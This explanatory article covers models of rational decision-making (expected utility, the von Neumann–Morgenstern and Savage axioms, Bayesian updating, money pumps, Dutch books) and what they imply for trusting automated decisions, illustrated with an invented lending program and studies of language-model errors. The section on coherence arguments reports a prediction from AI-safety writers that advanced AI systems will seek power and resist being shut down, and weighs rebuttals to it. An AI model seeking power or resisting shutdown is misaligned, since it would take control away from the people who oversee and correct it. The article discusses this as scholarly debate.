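# Models of rational decision-making in artificial agents, and what they mean for trust in automated decisions

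## What a rational machine decision is and what trusting it involves

A model of rational decision-making is a mathematical account of which option a person or machine ought to choose, given the available information and a particular aim. Economists and philosophers developed the main models to describe how people should choose. Computer scientists adopted them in the middle of the twentieth century to define what an intelligent machine should do and to guide the building of one. The models are now also used to evaluate automated decisions. When software approves a loan or advises a doctor, the person responsible for the result needs a way to say what a good decision would have been and where a bad one went wrong.

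### Agents and decision problems

"Agent" has a broad meaning in this field. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, and much of the vocabulary for rational machines is his. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which includes thermostats as well as people. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent more precisely, by a function that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns an action. The program is the code that computes this function on a particular machine. The function has a value at every moment, including "no action yet" while the machine is still calculating, so a fast program and a slow one that would reach the same answer implement different functions.

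A policy is a rule for choosing an option in each situation. It has to handle a decision problem, which consists of a set of options, the outcomes each may have, how likely those outcomes are, and how good they are. The likelihoods are the agent's "beliefs", which here means only the probabilities the system assigns to outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the standard the decision ought to serve.

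A hypothetical lending program handles one application at a time and can lend or refuse. If it lends and the borrower repays, the lender gains 1,000. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 9,000. If the program refuses, the lender gains and loses nothing. The program's belief is the probability that this applicant will default, which it estimates from income, debts and past borrowing. Its policy might be to lend whenever that probability is below some cut-off. The cut-off can be chosen using expected utility theory. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

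Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, use a similar credit-scoring system as their running example. They caution that most so-called decision systems only produce recommendations, which a person may follow or ignore, whereas a decision changes something in the world, such as who gets the money. The invented program makes a decision if its output releases the funds, but only a recommendation if a loan officer has to sign first.

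All the parts of a decision problem have to be present. Without the 9,000, no probability of default, however accurate, settles whether to lend. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and that organisations now often use to recommend decisions, can fail to notice that a part is missing. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on short cases with two possible actions. In half of the cases, an irrelevant sentence of the same length replaced the cost of one or both kinds of mistake. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11 to 43% of the time. Training on such cases raised the figure to 93% or more for five of the six, so training can correct this weakness, at least in simple cases like these.

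### Reasoning well and acting well

A program can be rational in how it reasons or in how it behaves. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, ties rational reasoning to correct inference and rational behaviour to acting for the best expected outcome, however the action is chosen. A lending program that only looks up answers in a large table does no inference but could still behave rationally. Another program could infer each applicant's risk correctly and then, because of a bug, lend to the people it should refuse.

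AI researchers have mostly cared about behaviour, partly because they can observe it. As Russell and Subramanian put it, "What counts in the first instance is what it does". But behaviour alone is not quite enough for someone deciding whether to depend on a system in future. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language-model configurations on a set of financial-risk problems. In one problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna correctly escalated a case even though it had converted the collateral wrongly and understated the lender's exposure. A test that scored only the decision would have passed it, but the same error on a client nearer the limit could have changed the decision.

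Rational behaviour also differs from success. The "best expected outcome" is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can be perfectly rational without knowing the future. A loan that ends in a 9,000 loss may have been a sound decision, and a loan made by a reckless program may well be repaid. A long run of losses, however, is evidence that the program's probabilities are wrong.

### Four standards, and no agreed definition

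The survey presents four standards from Russell for judging how rational a machine is. Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action, given the information available. Choosing takes time, so no real machine can do this outside trivial settings. Calculative rationality means eventually returning the choice that was right when the deliberation began. A chess program can meet this standard while taking 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and a lending program can meet it even if its decision comes after the applicant has borrowed elsewhere. Bounded rationality, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, describes an agent with limited time, information and computing power that searches only until it finds an option that is good enough. A program has bounded optimality if no other program could do better on the same machine in the same environment. In *Defining Intelligence*,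 Russell describes this as the best program once one accepts that the machine "doesn't run infinitely fast".

This list is not fully settled. In their earlier paper, Russell and Subramanian treated Simon's idea separately and gave third place to "metalevel rationality", the best choice of which calculations to run before acting. Computational rationality is also hard to place. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, define it as finding the decisions "with highest expected utility" while taking the costs of computation into account. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi place it nearest to bounded optimality, although the definition's wording is very close to the statistician I. J. Good's 1971 definition of what Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality.

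A person who must answer for a program can still use perfect rationality to judge single answers, because it defines the right choice given the beliefs and utilities. It is a poor standard for blaming the program, since no program could meet it. Bounded optimality is a fairer standard for the program, but it can make the people who deployed the program look better than they should. The best possible lending program for a cheap machine may still lend badly, and the lender could have bought a better machine or kept the decision with its staff.

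The standards have several sources. Russell traces the central idea to Aristotle, for whom deliberation concerns the means to an end already given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by averaging the values of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory axioms in the twentieth. Early AI turned to logic instead. In 1958, John McCarthy proposed that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This rule is little help to a lender, because no loan is guaranteed to be repaid. Simon's bounded rationality began as a critique of his colleagues' perfectly rational "economic man", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry. Psychologists meanwhile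 collected experiments in which people break the rules of logic and probability. They still disagree over whether this shows that people are irrational or that the rules are the wrong test for creatures with limited time and attention.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that there is no agreed definition of a rational agent, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science ranks rationality among the least well-defined of the field's central concepts. Anyone told that a system is "rational" therefore needs to know which standard is meant. Economists tend to equate rationality with consistent preferences, while many philosophers ask for justified beliefs. A lending program that assigned every applicant called Smith a 90% chance of default, and acted on this with complete consistency, would be rational by the first standard but not the second.

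### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose a loan officer reviews the invented program's output and makes the final decision on each loan. Her reliance on the program is what she does with that output. If she follows it in 95 cases out of 100, anyone with the records can count them. Her trust is a willingness to depend on the program where it could let her down, and the records don't show that directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that either can occur without much of the other. The officer may distrust the program but follow it because her employer requires it, or think highly of it and still overrule it in a particular case. A staff survey about trust is therefore weak evidence of whether staff follow the program when it is right.

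A program is trustworthy when it has the properties that justify trusting it, such as accurate probabilities and an objective that fits the job. Staff may still distrust a program that has these properties, or trust one that lacks them after a few months of lucky results.

Many philosophers think trust requires more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, they treat trust as reliance plus some further factor, but disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier's proposal, the best known, is that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but a broken one doesn't betray them. By that test, it is doubtful whether anyone can trust a lending program. The entry also suggests that, past some point, the more one monitors and constrains another party, the less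 one trusts them. On that view, an officer who rechecks every file would be relying on the program without trusting it, and the lender might reasonably prefer that.

### Explanation and justification

An applicant whom the program turns down may ask why, wanting either an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes what led the system to its decision. For example, two recent defaults and a low income pushed the estimated risk above the cut-off, though a stable job lowered it slightly. The explanation is faithful if those factors did produce the decision. A justification gives reasons why refusing was good, or at least permissible. It would have to include why past defaults are a fair basis for refusing credit and why the cut-off is where it is.

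Tajouri and colleagues draw the same distinction with a slightly different emphasis. For them, explanations describe how a decision came about, while justifications offer reasons that aim to make it acceptable, above all to the person it affects. A persuasive speaker can win acceptance for a bad refusal, so acceptance is not the same as merit. But on either reading, explaining a decision differs from justifying it. "The program refused you because of your postcode" could be a faithful explanation, and it would make the refusal harder to defend. Conversely, a lender might have excellent grounds for refusing an applicant whom the program rejected for some irrelevant reason.

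### Where a decision can fail

A decision can go wrong in its probabilities, its objective, the calculation that combines them, or the fit between the decision model and the system actually running.

The lending program's probabilities are wrong if it estimates an applicant's risk of default at 4% when 12% of such applicants default. The probabilities also should not change with how much the decision-maker stands to lose, because that does not affect how likely an event is on the given evidence. Yet when Yamin and colleagues added payoffs to a case and left the evidence unchanged, the probabilities their small models produced, again without written reasoning, shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points on average, after allowing for random variation.

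The objective fails if its numbers leave out something that matters. Russell thinks this is close to unavoidable outside the laboratory, because people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. In the lending example, a refusal scores 0 because only the lender's outcome is counted. The score leaves out the loss to an applicant who would have repaid and who misses out on a house because of the refusal. LaCroix (2026) draws on the economics of principals and agents to sort the sources of misalignment in AI systems into objectives, information and principals, the parties on whose behalf a system acts. The last category matters because a program could have excellent probabilities, make no arithmetic errors and serve its lender's objective exactly, and an applicant could still object that it was working for the wrong people.

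Calculation fails when a system has the right inputs but makes the wrong choice. In another of the problems that Yousefi and colleagues set, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had to check a borrower's risk under stressed conditions against a monitoring threshold of 15%. It correctly calculated the stressed probability of default as 23.62%, but then compared the threshold with the unstressed figure of 13.39% and reported no breach. As they stress, one case doesn't show how often this happens. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) provides counts from eighteen AI systems given the same 19,663 situations, and checks both whether each system read the facts correctly and whether it took the right action. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of the wrong decisions came in situations where the system had every measured fact right. That share is bound to look high for good systems, since they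 seldom misread the facts. It is more telling that the action was still wrong in 10 to 21% of the situations where all the measured facts were right.

Fit is the least familiar of the four. A lending program written as an explicit formula works as the decision model describes, bugs aside. A language model may state a 5% risk of default and recommend a refusal, but the 5% may have played no part in the recommendation. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this without looking inside the model. They gave language models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one session and for a decision in another, and compared both with the true diagnosis. If the stated probability included all the model's information about the diagnosis, also knowing its decision would not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the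 decisions carried information that the stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

Poor fit and poor calculation can lead to the same choices. When the six small models in the missing-cost experiment answered without written reasoning, they chose against their own stated probability in between a quarter and a half of decisions. They may have combined the numbers badly, or the stated probability may have had no bearing on the choice. Asking for written steps lowered the rate to between 5 and 8% for three of the models, but this fits both explanations, because writing out the steps helps with the arithmetic and also makes the models use the stated probability. The difference matters to anyone who has to fix or audit the system. A calculator can fix bad arithmetic, but if the decisions don't depend on the stated probabilities, checking those probabilities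 won't show an auditor how the system decides.

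## Framing the decision as expected-utility maximisation

Expected utility theory turns a decision problem into arithmetic. As a formula, the expected utility of an option is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here, a is an option, o is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The sign Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". On this theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest total.

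### The lending decision

In the invented lending example, let p be the applicant's probability of default, and let one unit of money count as one unit of utility. Then:

EU(lend) = (1 − p) × 1,000 + p × (−9,000) = 1,000 − 10,000p

EU(refuse) = 0

So the program should lend when p is below 0.10 and refuse when it is above. A loan with a 5% risk of default has an expected gain of 500, and one with a 12% risk has an expected loss of 200. These figures are averages over many such loans.

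The cut-off equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so it stays at 0.10 if both double but changes if only one does. A small lender that a single default could bankrupt might score a default at −19,000, because the harm goes beyond the money lost. Its cut-off would then be 0.05.

The formula also shows which errors in the probabilities matter. If the program estimates a 1% risk as 5%, it lends either way. If it estimates a 12% risk as 4%, it calculates an expected gain of 600 per loan and lends, but the lender loses an average of 200 on each.

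### From preferences to utilities

Nothing so far explains why anyone should rank options by an average. A lender could rank them by their worst outcome instead, though it would then never lend. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern published a defence of averaging that starts from an agent's preferences and derives the utilities from them. They treated each option as a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A loan with a 5% risk of default is a lottery with a 95% chance of repayment and a 5% chance of default. They assumed that preferences among lotteries obey four axioms:

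- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C to a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C. The same goes for any other C and any other split.
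- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when it is low enough. No outcome is so bad that the agent would avoid even the tiniest risk of it at any price.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves this theorem in a form that a computer can check, but the lending example can illustrate the main idea.

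We set the utility of the best outcome, repayment, to 1 and that of the worst, default, to 0. Refusing the loan falls between them, so by continuity some gamble between repayment and default is exactly as good for the lender as refusing. For this lender, that gamble has a 90% chance of repayment, so refusing has a utility of 0.90. Any other outcome gets its utility the same way. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery no better or worse. For instance, an even chance of refusal and repayment becomes a 95% chance of repayment and a 5% chance of default, because half of 0.90 plus half of 1 is 0.95. Every lottery therefore reduces to some chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

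The scale from 0 to 1 is arbitrary. Multiplying each number by 10,000 and subtracting 9,000 restores the original values of 1,000, 0 and −9,000 without changing any decision. The theorem also concerns only what an agent would choose. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it had a utility function, whether or not any such numbers exist inside it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which is reasonable for dice, but nobody gives a lender the probability that a particular applicant will default. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. If an agent would rather win a prize if Jones defaults than win the same prize if Smith defaults, it is treating Jones's default as more likely. Savage's axioms require this ordering to stay the same whatever the prize, and they assume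 that events can be divided finely enough to turn the ordering into exact numbers. His version of independence, the sure-thing principle, requires an agent comparing two options to ignore any circumstances in which both lead to the same result. An agent that satisfies all his axioms acts as if it had one definite probability for each event and a utility function.

These probabilities are the agent's own. Nothing in the axioms connects them with how often people like Jones default. (Arguments about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however things turn out, support the rules of probability by another route, but they don't make the connection either.)

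### Decisions in sequence

A loan made today affects which loans the lender can make next year. The standard model for such sequences is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the options in each state, the immediate reward from each option, and the probability that an option leads from one state to another. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that bears on the future. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed that the best policy satisfies an equation linking the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow:

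V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the most the agent can expect to gain from state s onwards, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward from option a, and s′ is a possible next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose, to extend the invented example, that an applicant with a 12% risk of default will ask for a second loan of the same size if she repays the first, and that her risk will by then have fallen to 5%. Later rewards are not discounted, so γ is 1. The calculation starts with the second application, where lending is worth 500 and refusing 0, so that state has a value of 500. At the first application, lending loses 200 on average but brings an 88% chance of reaching the second, which adds 440. Lending is therefore worth 240 in total, and the program should make the loan. Counting the second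 loan raises the cut-off for the first from 0.10 to about 0.14. An auditor who checked each loan separately would wrongly record this one as a mistake.

Working from the last decision to the first like this is called backward induction.

The example also assumes that the program knows the applicant's risk in each state. In a partially observed Markov decision process, some of the state is hidden, so the agent assigns probabilities to the hidden part and updates them as evidence comes in. Suppose that out of 100 similar applicants, 80 always repay and 20 default 60% of the time, and that the program can't tell them apart. On the first loan, 12 applicants default and 88 repay, including 8 of the unreliable ones. The share of unreliable applicants is therefore 20% in the original group but 9% among those who repaid, and a single repayment lowers the estimated risk of default from 12% to about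 5.5%. A refusal provides no such evidence, so a program that refuses everyone near the cut-off never collects the data that would show which of them were safe.

### Money pumps

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson introduces the idea with a professor who is offered three job contracts: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige costs her only a little pay. But she prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

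She starts with the full professorship. The dean offers to swap it for the assistant professorship for a 20-dollar bribe, and she accepts. She pays another 20 dollars for the associate professorship, which she prefers to the assistant one, and 20 more to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

A professor who knew all the offers in advance would escape. By backward induction, she would see that taking the associate post leads to paying for the full professorship, and that she would rather stop at the assistant post. So she would make one trade, which she wanted, and then decline the associate post.

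Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for 20 dollars and to make no more offers. If she declines, he offers the associate post, and if she declines that too, the assistant post. She knows that she would accept the assistant post if it were offered, since she prefers it to the full professorship. She would therefore accept the associate post when it was offered, since she prefers it to the assistant post she would otherwise end up with. Her choice at the start is then between the associate post and the full professorship less 20 dollars. She prefers the latter, so this time she pays despite her foresight, although she could have kept her contract for free by declining every offer.

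The argument assumes that what the agent should choose at any point depends only on the options still open to it. Much of the later debate is about this assumption.

### The Allais objection

The best-known objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with four lotteries that pay the following amounts in dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
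|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Lottery 2 | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Lottery 3 | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Lottery 4 | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people choose lottery 1 over lottery 2, because it makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose lottery 4 over lottery 3, because a 10% chance of 5 million looks better than an 11% chance of 1 million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, so by independence they should not affect the choice. Without them the two pairs are identical, so anyone who prefers lottery 1 should also prefer lottery 3. Choosing lottery 1 requires 0.11 × U(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × U(5 million) + 0.01 × U(0), and choosing lottery 4 requires it to be smaller, so no utility function allows both choices, however cautious the person is about money.

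One reply is that the table leaves out a difference between two of the outcomes. Drawing ticket 1 in lottery 2 means getting nothing after giving up a guaranteed million, which may feel much worse than getting nothing in lottery 4. If these are different outcomes, the choices no longer violate the axiom. However, anyone can excuse any pattern of choices by splitting outcomes finely enough. Gustafsson would count two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference.

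He also gives a money-pump argument for independence. Applied to these choices, someone holds lottery 4, arranged in two stages. She has an 11% chance of reaching the second stage, where she has a 10-in-11 chance of winning 5 million. She knows that if she gets that far, someone will offer her a certain million instead. If she would accept, she effectively holds lottery 3, which she likes less than lottery 4. So she pays a small fee in advance to cancel the offer, although she could have declined it for free.

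Gustafsson thinks the natural response, resolving now to decline the offer later, is irrational. When the offer comes, the agent will prefer the million, all things considered, and the plan will no longer serve her aims. If something physically prevents her from accepting, he regards that as a different decision problem. His argument is more convincing for people than for programs, because a programmer can write "decline the offer" into the code and usually does choose the whole policy in advance.

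Certainty appeals less to the lender than to someone facing a single life-changing gamble. Over thousands of loans, the average gain or loss per loan comes close to its expected value, unless many borrowers default at once, as they do in a recession.

A related puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg challenges Savage's use of probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that they consider red more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. People seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't know, and no single set of probabilities is consistent with both choices.

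### Incomplete preferences

Completeness has had doubters from the beginning. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts Savage among the theorists who have argued against treating it as a requirement of rationality. It also lists everyday reasons why a comparison may fail, such as obscure options or the effort of working out which is better. Choosing between two things doesn't prove that the chooser ranks them, which weakens the usual defence of completeness, that people do choose in the end.

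*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes a test that separates indifference from having no ranking. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. Philosophers call this lack of ranking a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

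The invented lender could easily have such a gap. Its directors may be unable to rank a policy that earns more against one that approves more first-time buyers, and an extra 100 of profit may not change that. To write a utility function, they would have to set an exchange rate between the two goals. Data collection can also hide the gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people whose judgements help to train AI systems generally have to pick one of two answers and cannot record that they can't compare them.

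In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) analyse tests like the one with the extra dollar and conclude that the results need not threaten rational choice. But dropping completeness does make the other axioms harder to keep. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) starts from the modest principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one of the second. It proves that, over a wide enough range of options, an agent with gaps in its preferences can't satisfy both this principle and independence.

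In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), people's choices in experiments appear to violate completeness and transitivity together. Established theories relax one or the other, and researchers have yet to test a model of the standard kind that relaxes both.

### Do coherence arguments apply to AI systems?

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, refers to "a large family of coherence theorems" that link self-defeating behaviour to inconsistent preferences. The argument is that advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers, because any agent that doesn't will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, and advanced AI systems won't. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in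 none. Authors often go on to predict that advanced AI systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

Thornley replies that no theorem supports the opening step. The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about dominated strategies. Dutch-book theorems do involve sure losses, but they constrain probabilities rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

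A critic in the comments under the essay objected that every theorem has assumptions and that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. He offered a small theorem: if an agent has a price for every swap between two situations, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences contain no three-step cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem. But an agent with a price for every swap has complete preferences by assumption, and having no such cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The two eventually agreed on most of the substance, including that completeness needs a separate argument.

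A money pump for completeness does exist. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and the gap remains even if A is made slightly worse. The agent might swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. It would end up worse off than it started, but its preferences never required it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy may swap A for B, but it will then keep B. He argues that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can see the coming offers and reason backwards from them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen develops the idea into a formal choice rule and proves that agents who follow it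 are immune to all pumps that work by compulsion.

Gustafsson had considered a similar rule, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He accepts that if rationality required this, his own argument for completeness would fail. But he sees nothing irrational in deviating. He argues that once A is gone, the agent's earlier chance to keep it is a sunk cost. If the agent ignores lost options, he can construct four successive offers in which caution about its later choices compels it to pay at the start for what it already has.

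Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent's choice may depend on options it no longer has. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require an agent to remember them. For predicting or designing machines, though, Thornley needs only the weaker claim that an agent could follow his policy and would have good reason to. A program can follow the policy by keeping a list of the options it has turned down.

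*Why not subagents* raises a different objection, that agents with gaps in their preferences will "tend to contract/precommit in ways which complete their preferences" because they would gain by it. Thornley answers that this follows only if agents use one short-sighted rule, comparing each offer with what they currently hold and ignoring what they have turned down before.

Continuity has a weaker defence than the other axioms. Someone who won't accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar violates it. Gustafsson shows that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, which he calls "almost a money-pump argument". The argument involves no guaranteed loss, and some people would consider the payment reasonable.

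Even flawless money-pump arguments wouldn't show that a capable AI system will satisfy the axioms. Immunity to money pumps is useful only if someone is in a position to run one, and a swindler can always lie instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also cites a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms, so agents with those functions have to approximate. Organisations can also succeed despite inconsistent preferences. Three directors who vote by majority can collectively prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each of them is perfectly consistent, yet company boards go on voting. These objections leave room for a weaker claim, close to the one Grace (2021) defends in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that pressure to avoid waste may push systems towards coherence without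 making them fully coherent.

The prediction is also uninformative by itself, because any record of behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. Even the professor's circle of trades is consistent if she values an associate post on Tuesday differently from one on Wednesday. Knowing that a lending program maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict whom it will refuse unless we also know the utilities and probabilities it uses.

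### Disputing beliefs and values separately

Once the lender has stated its probabilities and values, people can dispute each separately. If the program refuses an applicant because it estimates her risk of default at 12%, she might show that the file contains someone else's missed payment and that her risk is really 5%. The loan then has an expected value of 500 by the lender's own values, so the program should lend to her even if those values stay the same. Another applicant might accept the 12% estimate but object that the lender counts only its own money. If refusing someone who would have repaid costs that person 2,000, and the lender agrees to count this loss, the cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and the program should lend to him. Better data on defaults could settle the dispute over the missed payment, but not whether the lender should count an applicant's loss.

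Separating the probability from the loss depends on having the numbers. An auditor who sees only one refusal can't recover them, because a 12% risk of losing 9,000 leads to the same decision as a 5% risk of losing 20,000. Savage's method could in principle distinguish the two cases, but only if the auditor could observe many more choices and the program obeyed his axioms.

Obeying the axioms also doesn't make the probabilities or utilities correct. A program that puts every applicant's risk of default at a third of its true level can satisfy all the axioms, but it will lend to people with a 25% risk of default. A program with accurate probabilities can also satisfy them even if its designer entered the loss from a default as 900 instead of 9,000. Its cut-off is then about 0.53, so it will lend to some people who are more likely than not to default.

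## Supplying probabilities and checking them

Someone has to supply the lending formula with a probability of default and check that probability. The usual starting point is a base rate, the share of similar applicants who have defaulted. The program then adjusts that rate using the information in the applicant's file.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the adjustment:

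P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, such as "this applicant will default", and E is a piece of evidence. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence is overall.

In the invented lending example, suppose that 5% of applicants default and that one applicant's file shows a missed electricity bill. In the lender's records, 30% of defaulters had missed such a bill beforehand, compared with 10% of those who repaid. Out of 1,000 applicants, that makes 15 of the 50 defaulters and 95 of the other 950. So 15 of the 110 people with a missed bill default, or 13.6%. The loan has an expected gain of 500 at a 5% chance of default but an expected loss of about 364 at 13.6%, so the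 program should refuse it.

A missed bill is three times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay, so it multiplies the odds of default by three, from 1:19 to 3:19. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, and the order makes no difference. But each new multiplier has to allow for the evidence already counted. If a missed gas bill comes from the same bad month as the missed electricity bill, multiplying by three twice exaggerates the risk.

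### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A program can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to a bad prior or misleading records, so its probabilities still need checking. Coherence only requires them to be consistent with each other, while calibration requires them to match observed frequencies. An accurate forecaster gives a high probability of default to each person who goes on to default and a low one to each person who repays.

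Suppose three invented forecasters assess the same 100 applicants, 12 of whom would default:

| Forecaster | Stated risk of default | Calibrated? | Lender's total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% for everyone | No | −20,000 |
| B | 12% for everyone | Yes | 0 |
| C | 30% for the 12 who default, 5% for the 88 who repay | No | +88,000 |

All three forecasters are coherent if their probabilities of default and repayment add up to 100% for each applicant. Forecaster B is also calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that a forecaster that always predicts the average is perfectly calibrated. But B can't tell one applicant from another, so the lender using it refuses everyone. Forecaster C is badly calibrated, since none of the applicants it puts at 5% risk default and all of those it puts at 30% do, yet it leads to the right decision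 every time. If C separately put the safe applicants' chance of repayment at 90%, it would also be incoherent, but it would still be the most useful of the three.

### Dutch books

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting in 1937. His theorem treats each stated probability as a price at which the agent will buy or sell a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. For any finite collection of events whose logical relationships are known, the stated probabilities are consistent with some probability distribution if and only if no set of bets at those prices makes a profit in every outcome. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. One half of the proof is short. If the prices fit a distribution, every bet has an average profit of zero under it, so no set of bets can make a profit in every outcome.

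Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a language model that gave inconsistent probabilities for a stock's return on the next trading day, measured against the stock's standard deviation, a gauge of how much it usually moves. The model put the probability of a fall of up to one standard deviation at 0.4000, of a rise of less than one at 0.3833, and of one or the other at 0.8167. The first two events cannot both happen, so their probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

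A bettor can buy a third of a contract on each of the two smaller ranges for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a contract on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either smaller range, the bettor collects a third on that range's contract and pays out a third on the combined one. If it lands elsewhere, no contract pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.011 per unit staked. This figure also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence, because they would add up if the two smaller ranges' probabilities were each raised by 0.011 and the combined range's were lowered by the same amount.

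The full study made 365,100 requests for probabilities, covering 15 models and 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). In the main test, a model received the previous 60 daily returns and answered 14 questions about the next day, each in a separate session, as if they came from different users. The average guaranteed profit ranged about a hundredfold, from 0.0021 per unit staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

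Accuracy varied much less. The average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect, ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. This is probably partly because even an excellent forecaster can predict little about tomorrow's stock returns. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

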